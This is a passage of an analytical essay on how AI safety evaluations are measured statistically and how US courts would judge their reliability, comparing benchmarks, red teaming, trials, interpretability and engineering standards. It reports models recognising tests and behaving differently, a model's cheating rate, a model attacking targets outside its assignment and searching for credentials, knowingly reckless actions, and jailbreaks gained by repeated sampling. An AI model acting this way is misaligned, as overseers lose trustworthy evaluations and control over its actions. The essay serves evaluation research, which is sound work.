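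Attackers can also try the same prompt many times. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, a developer who samples one answer will usually see no failure, but someone who samples 392 has a 98% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, according to a calculation in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The model's settings also matter. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled answers to one prompt at two values of temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A developer that tested only at 0.7 could truthfully report no failures for a product that lets customers choose 1.0.

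Nazeri and colleagues also found a way to calculate a minimum harm rate when harmful answers are too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer. For a given prompt, their program steers the model towards harmful answers, then adds up the probabilities the unsteered model gives to the ones it finds. The harm rate for that prompt must be at least this total, provided the grader is right that those answers are harmful. The method covers one prompt at a time and needs the model's probabilities, which an outside tester may not have.

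*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for predicting failures in heavy use from a small test. The method estimates how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only a pass or failure, and then extrapolates from the riskiest queries. With 1,000 queries, a tester can measure how the risk grows between the top 1% and the top 0.1%, and from that predict how risky the worst of 100,000 queries would be. This takes far fewer queries than testing all 100,000, but it depends on the trend continuing beyond the data.

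### Whether the test could have found the harm

According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, when a trial reports no side effects, medical reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. If a grader recognises only half of harmful answers, 520 answers without a flag put the upper limit on the real harm rate at 1.15%, not 0.57%. If the testers could not have elicited the ability in question, the limit is meaningless.

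To find out whether a test would detect an ability, testers run it on a positive control, a model known to have that ability, and record how often they detect it. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate, without which nobody can judge how much a clean result proves.

A high success rate against the control isn't enough, because the procedure might succeed just as often against an acceptable model. Suppose a red team spends a week attacking a model and fails. The likelihood ratio of that failure is the chance of failing against an acceptable model divided by the chance of failing against an unsafe one. The rates below are invented. Kaur uses the first three pairs.

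| Success against an unsafe model | Success against an acceptable model | Likelihood ratio of one failed campaign | Likelihood ratio of three failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 729 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1% | 2 | 7.8 |

The first three procedures have the same attack success rate against unsafe models, but the third provides no evidence. The fourth succeeds much less often than the second but provides more evidence. When the harm rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failed campaign using the first procedure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean answers. For rare harms, money is therefore probably better spent on improving the procedure than on writing more prompts.

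Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because skilled attackers choose each prompt based on the last answer. A developer that counts 300 prompts from three campaigns as 300 independent trials greatly overstates its evidence. To get another independent trial, it has to start again with different people, or at least without carrying over anything from earlier campaigns.

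The testers' success rate against the control is uncertain. If they succeed in 9 of 10 campaigns, the best estimate is 90%, but the 95% lower confidence limit is 61%. At that lower limit, and with a 10% success rate against acceptable models, one failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 2.3 instead of 9. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, because the testers first need a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

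Evaluation awareness can defeat a good control, because a model that recognises the test and hides an ability will be harder to catch than a control that doesn't hide it. More prompts may not help, since the model can apply the same decision to all of them, and the 520 answers are then closer to one observation than to 520.

### Testing the claim that an ability is absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses a hypothesis test to judge claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The tester fixes a threshold, such as a 1% success rate on a dangerous task, and assumes that the model's true rate is at least that high. The tester can conclude that the rate is lower only if the test result would be improbable under that assumption. This puts the burden of proof on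 whoever claims the ability is absent.

At the usual 5% error rate, 299 trials with no successes are enough to conclude that the success rate is below a 1% threshold. But a model with a true rate of 0.5%, which should pass, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a success. With 473 trials, the tester can accept one success and still conclude that the rate is below 1%.

Testing many abilities raises the standard for each. If ten abilities are all exactly at the threshold and the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi consider two corrections for this. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of abilities. With ten abilities, each test may wrongly clear a model only 0.5% of the time, which takes 528 clean trials, eight more than the developer's 520.

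They also propose sequential testing, in which the tester updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops when it crosses a limit set in advance. When the ability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives an example from ordinary software testing, where the tester checks whether an AI agent still completes 90% of its tasks or has dropped to 80%. A fixed test needs about 109 trials, while a sequential one needs about 52 on average if the agent still completes 90%. The tester must set the limits in advance, because stopping whenever the results look good will clear too many models.

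Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and showed that several widely cited findings that an ability was absent rested on too little data to support the thresholds in the accompanying policy claims. Kaur reaches a similar conclusion using a likelihood ratio. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's ICML test needs no prior odds, which makes it easier for a regulator to apply uniformly to every developer. Kaur's ratio suits a release board better, because the board can combine it with what it already knows and its own estimate of the consequences. Neither method makes up for a procedure that could not have found the ability.

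The tested task may also differ from the dangerous one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that nobody can run a trial of whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. Testers can instead ask the model multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. They would learn little about the chance of an attack from a 1% threshold on those questions, however many the model answered.

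### One success against many failures

One genuine success disproves the claim that "the model cannot give working instructions for this weapon." *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls such a success a lower bound on what the model can do. Failures don't establish an upper bound, because the model might succeed with another prompt or tool.

Testers should reproduce any success, because a grader may have mistaken confident nonsense for working instructions. If the whole procedure, including an expert's check, wrongly reports a success 5% of the time when the model lacks the ability, a reported success is up to 20 times as probable when the model has it. Kaur contrasts this with finding no successes on 520 ordinary prompts, which is about as probable whether or not the model has the ability, if even a capable model would rarely show it in response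 to such prompts.

"The model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of prompts in this category" is a claim about a rate, so a test can support it even if it finds a failure. If one of the 520 answers had been harmful, the 95% upper limit would have risen from 0.57% to 0.91%, still below 1%. Two harmful answers would have pushed it above 1%. One harmful answer can even be evidence of a lower rate. It is 6.8 times as probable in 520 prompts if the true rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, because a 1% rate would produce about five harmful answers. For rarer harms, one harmful answer is evidence of a higher rate. It nearly doubles the odds that the rate is 0.01% rather than 0.005%, while a result with no harmful answers changes those odds by less than 3%.

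A developer could therefore find a harmful answer, report it and still keep its claim about the rate. But the rate is an average over the prompts in the test, and an attacker needs only one prompt that works. If someone publishes that prompt, many people may send it, and the average over the original 520 prompts will no longer reflect what people ask the model.

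## Which evaluation methods would pass a court's reliability test

A federal judge applying *Daubert* and Rule 702 to a safety evaluation would ask whether anyone can test the method, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards govern its use, whether outsiders can repeat it, whether the field accepts it, and whether it fits the claim. A test can measure the wrong thing even if it is large enough to give a precise score.

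The judgements below are predictions of how courts would rule. "Likely to pass" means that most federal judges would probably let a qualified expert present a competent use of the method to a jury, though two judges could treat the same method differently. Many methods are likely to pass only for a narrower claim than the developer wants to make.

### Whether the score measures safety

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) distinguishes it from ecological validity, which is how closely the test setting resembles real use, and from inference validity, which concerns the conclusions the results can support. When a judge finds an "analytical gap" between an expert's data and opinion, as in *Joiner*, the problem is inference validity.

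Construct validity can fail at the first step, the choice of prompts. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts meant to break AI companies' usage policies. The models complied with 31% to 52% of them at the first attempt, without any jailbreak, and with as many as 94% in some categories. However, *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports that many of the prompts were innocuous. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly called for an answer that OpenAI's policy prohibited, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

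### Fixed benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 test only for known kinds of harm with predetermined triggers, 166 rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail, and only 72 describe their blind spots. A pass rate counts every failure as equally bad and doesn't measure how often users make each kind of request.

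To correct for the second problem, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful test prompts that a model fails to refuse by the share of real requests that are of the same kind. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm and 0.14% were hateful or toxic. The estimated failure rate among all requests is therefore about one in 91,000 for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hateful or toxic content. Although the refusal rates are similar, failures involving hateful or toxic content would be about six times as common. This assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, which may not be true.

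Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but outsiders may not be able to reach the model they want to test. Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded this on about 8% of the tasks in its index and included the older model's answers, so its scores describe a blend of the two models. Vals AI, another tester, published one set of scores that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The blended score is suitable evidence for a claim about the product, since customers get the same blend, but not for a claim about Fable 5 itself.

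Fixed benchmarks are likely to pass a court's reliability test when an expert uses them to support a narrow claim, such as "this version refused 94% of these prompts". The expert would need other evidence to claim that the model is safe.

### Red teaming by people and programs

Manual red teaming is likely to pass as proof that a model has a weakness, but unlikely to pass as proof that it has none. Red teamers who get working weapon instructions out of a model have a transcript, and anyone with the same model can try the attack again. *Kumho* lets experts rely on professional experience, so a court would probably admit their testimony. A week of improvised attacks that all failed is harder to assess, because nobody could repeat it exactly and its error rate is unknown unless the team has also attacked a model known to have the weakness.

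Automated red teaming usually produces an attack success rate, and developers compare these rates to argue that one model is safer than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such comparisons are valid only if both rates accurately measure quantities that make sense to compare. They recommend that testers begin with a threat model that defines what counts as a success, which harmful requests matter and what the attacker may do.

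The main example Chouldechova and colleagues give is a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported an 89% success rate for their own jailbreak and 31% for a rival method on Meta's Llama 2. For each prompt, Huang's team sampled 392 answers with their own method and submitted the most harmful-looking one for grading, but sampled only one answer with the rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. When they repeated part of the experiment, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The large gains came from trying many times at settings that made the answers more varied.

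They also sent each of the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues to a Llama 2 model 50 times, without any jailbreak. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but simply repeating the prompt may account for much of a sophisticated attack's apparent success.

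OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra avoids part of this problem. In one test, OpenAI used attackers that adapt to the model's replies and reported, for each number of attempts, how often the model avoided giving unsafe help in all of them. A court would probably admit a rate like this, which is tied to a stated attacker and number of attempts, but exclude any part of an expert's testimony that compared rates from tests with different rules.

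### Grading by another model

Automated tests often produce too many answers for people to read, so developers have another model grade them. The measured harm rate then depends on two kinds of grading error:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models that both give harmful answers half the time, and a grader that is right about 80% of the answers from each. Suppose the grader catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones. The measured harm rates are then 46% and 60%, so the second model looks more dangerous although the two are equally safe.

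Wrong flags matter even more when harm is rare. If a model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true one. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them, but a small error in the 1% figure would make the corrected rate badly wrong.

Researchers have seen these errors in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for harmful behaviour, which rarely happened with other models. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by Panfilov and colleagues in which harmful-sounding but useless answers fooled every monitor that judged models by their output.

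Grading by another model is likely to pass the reliability test for a narrower claim if people have checked a sample of the grader's judgements on answers from the model being evaluated, and the expert reports the grader's rates of false positives and false negatives. Without that check, a court would have little reason to trust the grader's count. An error rate measured on an earlier model's answers would not be an adequate substitute.

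### Controlled trials with novices

Controlled trials can show whether AI helps people do something dangerous. Researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without a model, then compare the groups' results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with an AI group and an internet group. Participants attempted five tasks from a genetic-engineering workflow in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent ethics board approved the protocol, and the researchers followed a reporting standard from medicine.

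An opposing lawyer would still have questions about the analysis plan and the funders. The researchers registered the trial before participants began, but registered its analysis plan only after the study had started. They did so before unblinding, so they had less opportunity to choose an analysis that favoured a particular answer. Two funders, one of them the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board. The funders were consulted about aspects of the design but had no authority over it.

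*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compares novices with AI to novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. More skilled users might have gained more, and a trial that finds no benefit may show only that its participants wrote poor prompts.

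Controlled trials are the method most likely to pass. Judges know them from drug cases, and the trials follow established standards and report a measure of uncertainty. Testimony would have to stay close to the people, tasks and models in the trial. Answering questions on a computer is different from working in a laboratory, and a result from mid-2025 models is weak evidence about a model released in late 2026.

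### Expert estimates

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for a probability or a severity rating when nobody can run an experiment. If the event has never happened, nobody can check their answers against outcomes, so their error rate is unknown. Researchers can ask the experts questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, but skill at those questions may not carry over to predicting a catastrophe.

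Benchmark designers rarely explain their estimates of severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. The other 22 rely on their designers' judgement or labels from a language model, or give no reason.

A court would probably let a microbiologist explain why a laboratory procedure is difficult for beginners, because this is ordinary professional knowledge. It would be unlikely to admit the same microbiologist's estimate that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack by two percentage points because, like the rejected testimony in *Daubert*, the estimate would rest on little beyond the expert's qualifications. The estimate could still help a company decide whether to release a model, since the company has to choose some figure.

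### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to learn how it produces its answers. Anthropic used such methods in its alignment assessment of Claude Mythos 5. The results indicated that when the model took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, it was aware that the actions were transgressive.

Simple interpretability tools can have a measured error rate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on linear probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, trained to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. On all six models, the probes had an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, so a probe at 0.7 ranks three in ten pairs wrongly.

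It is harder to show that something inside a model caused its behaviour. In a technique called steering, researchers add or subtract a pattern of activity inside the model and watch how its answers change. If a model becomes less safe when they suppress the pattern linked to recognising tests, they might conclude that recognising tests had made it behave safely. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) gives another possible explanation, which is that the pattern may overlap with one that controls refusals directly. The researchers found neurons involved in both, so a change in behaviour after steering does not establish the cause.

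For now, interpretability findings are therefore unlikely to pass as proof of a model's motives or proof that it has no hidden aims. Outsiders also cannot repeat the analysis on a closed model unless the developer gives them access to its internals. A probe with a measured error rate might pass for the narrower claim that it detects a specified pattern.

### Formal proof

A formal proof shows mathematically that a system meets a written specification. A computer can check every step, and anyone with the code and the proof can repeat the check. Both sides in a court case would probably accept that the proof is correct and argue about whether the specification covers what matters.

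Formal proof is likely to pass a court's reliability test, but only for the narrow property actually proved. Engineers might prove that the software around an AI agent never opens a connection to an address outside an approved list. They cannot yet prove that the agent "gives no dangerous help", because nobody knows how to write that as a precise specification. The minimum harm rate that Nazeri and colleagues calculate is also narrow, because it covers one prompt at a time.

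### Incidents and replayed tasks

Incident data comes from real use, so no one has to show that a test resembles real use. For example, a record of a model deleting a customer's files is evidence that it can do so in deployment. Evaluators can also use incidents to choose what to test next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) based one of its evaluations of Astra on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects.

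To estimate how often incidents happen, an expert needs to know how many times people used the model and what share of incidents were reported. A developer with few reports may have a safe model or may be poor at detecting harm. Incident data is therefore likely to pass as proof that an event happened, but unlikely to pass as proof of its frequency unless the expert can supply both figures.

To estimate how often serious misbehaviour would occur under realistic conditions, OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had each model write a new ending while another model simulated the tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's endings (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). If the flags were independent and the models equally prone to them, a gap that large would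 arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. Searching for credentials, one of the less serious categories, was more common with Astra.

OpenAI also checked how realistic the replays were. A model asked to pick the real ending from a pair, one real and one replayed, chose Astra's replayed ending 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. A court would probably admit the comparison between the two models on these tasks. But the rates themselves depend on the monitor's accuracy, and OpenAI's staff may use the models differently from its customers.

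### A safeguard judged by the Daubert factors

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's word choices so that a detector can recognise the text. The EU's AI Act requires markings on AI-generated content to be reliable and robust as far as technically feasible. Tamim and Khan (2026) asked in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* whether watermarks would also satisfy a court. They tested two published methods, KGW and Unigram, and an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text.

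| Result | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked texts that the detector missed | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Paraphrases that lost a watermark the detector had found | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Paraphrased human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |

Tamim and Khan concluded that each method meets only two of the five *Daubert* factors, testability and peer review. The error rates vary too much with the text and the attack, no forensic standards exist, and only researchers have accepted the methods. However, the study was small, and its texts were only 50 tokens long, which gives a detector little evidence. Google's production system may also perform better.

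The results badly undermine the argument that a text without a detected watermark must be human. But someone who relies on a positive result mainly needs to know the detector's false alarm rate. For KGW, the 95% upper limit on that rate is 1.6%. The detector found 30% of KGW's watermarks, so even at that limit, a positive result is about 19 times as probable for a watermarked text as for a human one. For SynthID-Text, the ratio is only about 4. A judge could reasonably admit a positive KGW result and exclude a negative one. None of the three methods, as tested, is likely to pass if offered as a general way to tell AI text from human text.

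Tamim and Khan also scored each method out of 60 on criteria drawn from *Daubert* and a guide to digital forensics. Unigram got 40, just enough for a conditional pass, although its detector missed 83% of the watermarks. A judge who only counted how many *Daubert* factors a method met could make a similar mistake.

### When the model recognises the test

Capable models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked which kind each was. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed model families. The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they act on that recognition. The scores also depended on the questions used and on which model had produced the real conversations.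 Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08.

Some models mention, unprompted, that they may be under evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated Astra before its release, and OpenAI published the results. Astra's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, partly because it had only three days for testing. The rate of such mentions varies by model and test, and *The Evaluation Differential* cites about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation.

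A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, which Anthropic looks for with interpretability tools. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. It objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

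Evidence on how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour is mixed. In a tentative experiment that took a couple of days, peralice added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Awareness can also make a model look worse. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but AISI could not tell how much this explained the attacks.

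These findings make measured error rates hard to interpret. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and never mistakes real use for one. If it recognises 41% of the test prompts, all its failures come from the other 59%, and its failure rate in real use is 1.7 times the measured rate. If it recognises 90%, the real rate is ten times the measured one. For the developer with 520 clean answers, if the model recognised 41% of the prompts, only about 307 would be informative, and the upper limit on the harm rate would rise from 0.57% to about 1%. If nobody knows what share the model recognised, the test can't establish an upper limit on the harm rate in real use.

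An expert could still tell a court how often the model failed under test conditions. To say how often it fails in real use, the expert would need evidence that it behaves the same way in both settings. *Kumho* is a further obstacle because it requires experts to be as rigorous in court as in professional practice, where some evaluators already refuse to draw this conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs too often expressed awareness of being tested. An expert who drew a firm conclusion from similar evidence would have to justify doing so.

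### What better reporting could fix

Some of these weaknesses lie in the reporting rather than the test. STREAM, a standard published in 2025, sets out what developers should disclose about chemical and biological evaluations so that readers can judge their rigor. Following it would help a judge see what the testers did, but a developer could report a poor test in full and still comply.

Preregistration requires researchers to state their method and main outcome before they see the results. It prevents a developer from running ten tests and presenting the best one as the one it had planned. Few safety evaluations are preregistered, though doing so would take little effort.

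Held-out tests use material that developers kept out of training. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of them written by an attacker model it had not used to generate Astra's training data. Good results on that half are better evidence that Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks. Outsiders can rarely check whether developers kept test material out of training. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 transparency index in which no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

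The tiers of disclosure that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for NeurIPS papers limit how strong a claim the evidence can support:

| Tier | Who can examine the test materials | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with enough detail to rerun the test | An ordinary scientific claim |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified claim |
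| Restricted | Nobody outside the developer | Background only, not a claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

Authors would also have to state which version of the model they tested, in what environment, with which safeguards and graders, and what uncertainty remains. For example, if a developer tested a model with 2,400 weapons-related prompts and admitted that it had not measured its grader's error rate or controlled for evaluation awareness, a reader would know why the result was weak, even without seeing the prompts.

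The main objection is that some tests are too dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that the materials need independent scrutiny but not publication. Ethics boards already review confidential patient data, and security teams examine software flaws before anyone announces them. The researchers admit that few people are qualified to review such tests and that some have ties to the developers. Their proposed panel would therefore exclude anyone who had worked with the developer in the past five years. It would start with at most five papers a year, far too few to cover the claims companies make in system cards.

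The reply is convincing for most tests, and a judge can similarly order the parties to exchange secret material under a protective order. This does not help a developer that refuses to show a test to anyone, because the other side could not examine the method and the judge would have only the developer's word that it worked.

### Predictions by method

| Method | Can it be tested? | Is the error rate known? | Do standards govern it? | Can outsiders repeat it? | Is it accepted? | Prediction |
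|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Yes | Usually only the sampling error | Few | Yes, with the prompts and the model | Widely used | Likely to pass for a narrower claim: the score on these prompts |
| Manual red teaming | Partly | Rarely | Few | Successful attacks only | Widely used | Likely to pass for a narrower claim: a weakness exists |
| Automated red teaming | Yes | Only if the grader's is | Few | Yes, with the attacker and the model | Widely used, though many comparisons are disputed | Likely to pass for a narrower claim: the success rate for a stated attacker and number of attempts |
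| Grading by another model | Yes | Sometimes | Few | Yes, with the grader and its instructions | Widely used | Likely to pass for a narrower claim, if people have checked its judgements on the same model |
| Controlled trial with novices | Yes | Yes | Yes, from medicine | Yes, at high cost | Yes | Likely to pass for the people, tasks and models tested |
| Expert elicitation | Rarely, for events that have never happened | Rarely | Some | Only by asking other experts | Disputed | Unlikely to pass for the probability of a catastrophe |
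| Interpretability | Partly | For simple probes | Few | Only with access to the model's internals | In research | Unlikely to pass as proof of motives or of the absence of hidden aims |
| Formal proof | Yes | Close to zero for the proof itself | Yes | Yes, with the code and the proof | Yes | Likely to pass for a narrower claim: the specified property |
| Incident data | Yes, against records | Missed incidents are hard to count | Some | Only with the records | Yes | Likely to pass for a narrower claim: the event happened |
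| Watermark detection | Yes | Varies too much | No forensic standards | Yes, with the detector | In research | Unlikely to pass as a general way to identify AI text |

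## What engineers require before a system is released

Safety engineers decide how good a test result has to be before anyone builds the system, whereas a court can admit a test result without deciding this. For an aircraft's flight controls or a reactor's emergency shutdown, engineers set a limit on how often the system may fail dangerously, and they make the limit stricter when the possible harm is worse.

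### Failure rates matched to the harm

Many industries follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, each level limits the chance that it fails when needed. For equipment that works continuously, such as a train's speed control, each level limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

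| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures, for continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

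Suppose a tank would burst once every ten years without a relief system, and the plant's owner will tolerate a burst once in 50,000 years. The relief system may then fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which puts it in SIL 3. On the same scale, a filter that misses 5% of attacks on an AI model would rank no higher than SIL 1. Even that rating overstates the filter's protection, because attackers, unlike excess pressure, look for the cases it misses.

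The best-known requirement comes from civil aviation, where a given catastrophic failure may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from past accidents. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought the resulting figure reasonable. At that rate, a given failure has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

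British law also requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), courts have taken this to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If an extra safeguard costs £2 million a year and prevents £1 million a year in expected harm, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. A safety regulator would probably still require it, because a cost of twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

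The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, combines this duty with fixed limits. It generally regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, a company has to keep looking for worthwhile precautions. Under this rule, an AI developer would have to show that its model falls below a danger threshold and also explain why it had left out any cheap safeguard that would have reduced the risk further.

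### Why testing cannot demonstrate the strictest rates

By the rule of three, engineers need about three billion hours of operation without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. That is about 342,000 years for one unit running day and night, or 342 years for a thousand units.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. A single failure would still be too few to estimate the rate with any precision.

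Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the required testing enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which removing bugs had cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. By their estimate, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testers find the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it lowers the failure rate less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A developer that patches each jailbreak it discovers probably faces the same diminishing returns.

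Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record implies about the future. If nobody knew anything about a system before it ran for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

t ÷ (t + s).

If nothing else is known about a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one is 50%, and the chance of another billion is one in a million. Any stronger claim needs strong prior evidence, and a developer's track record provides less than one might expect. If n earlier products all met the requirement and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is 92% for ten products. This calculation also assumes that the new product is of the same kind as the earlier ones, which is doubtful for an AI model with new abilities.

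Other evidence can raise confidence, but each kind has a weakness. A mathematical proof covers a description of the system, which may differ from the system in use. Backup programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even all the evidence combined could not establish the highest reliability levels for complex software.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure during testing falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. A model's safeguards against weapons requests fit this description better than flight controls do, because serious attackers are presumably few and a test prompt takes seconds. But someone still has to decide whether each answer is harmful. Littlewood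 and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test set-up and the method of judging its results.

Standards bodies have dealt with the problem partly by prescribing how engineers should work. The billion-hour figure for aircraft did not cover software faults. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at safety integrity level 4, yet recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. It also recommends development practices for each level. Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that the standard's users still did not agree on what following those practices proves about a system's reliability. AI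 developers that cite their careful procedures as evidence of safety also need to show what following those procedures proves.

### 275 million miles

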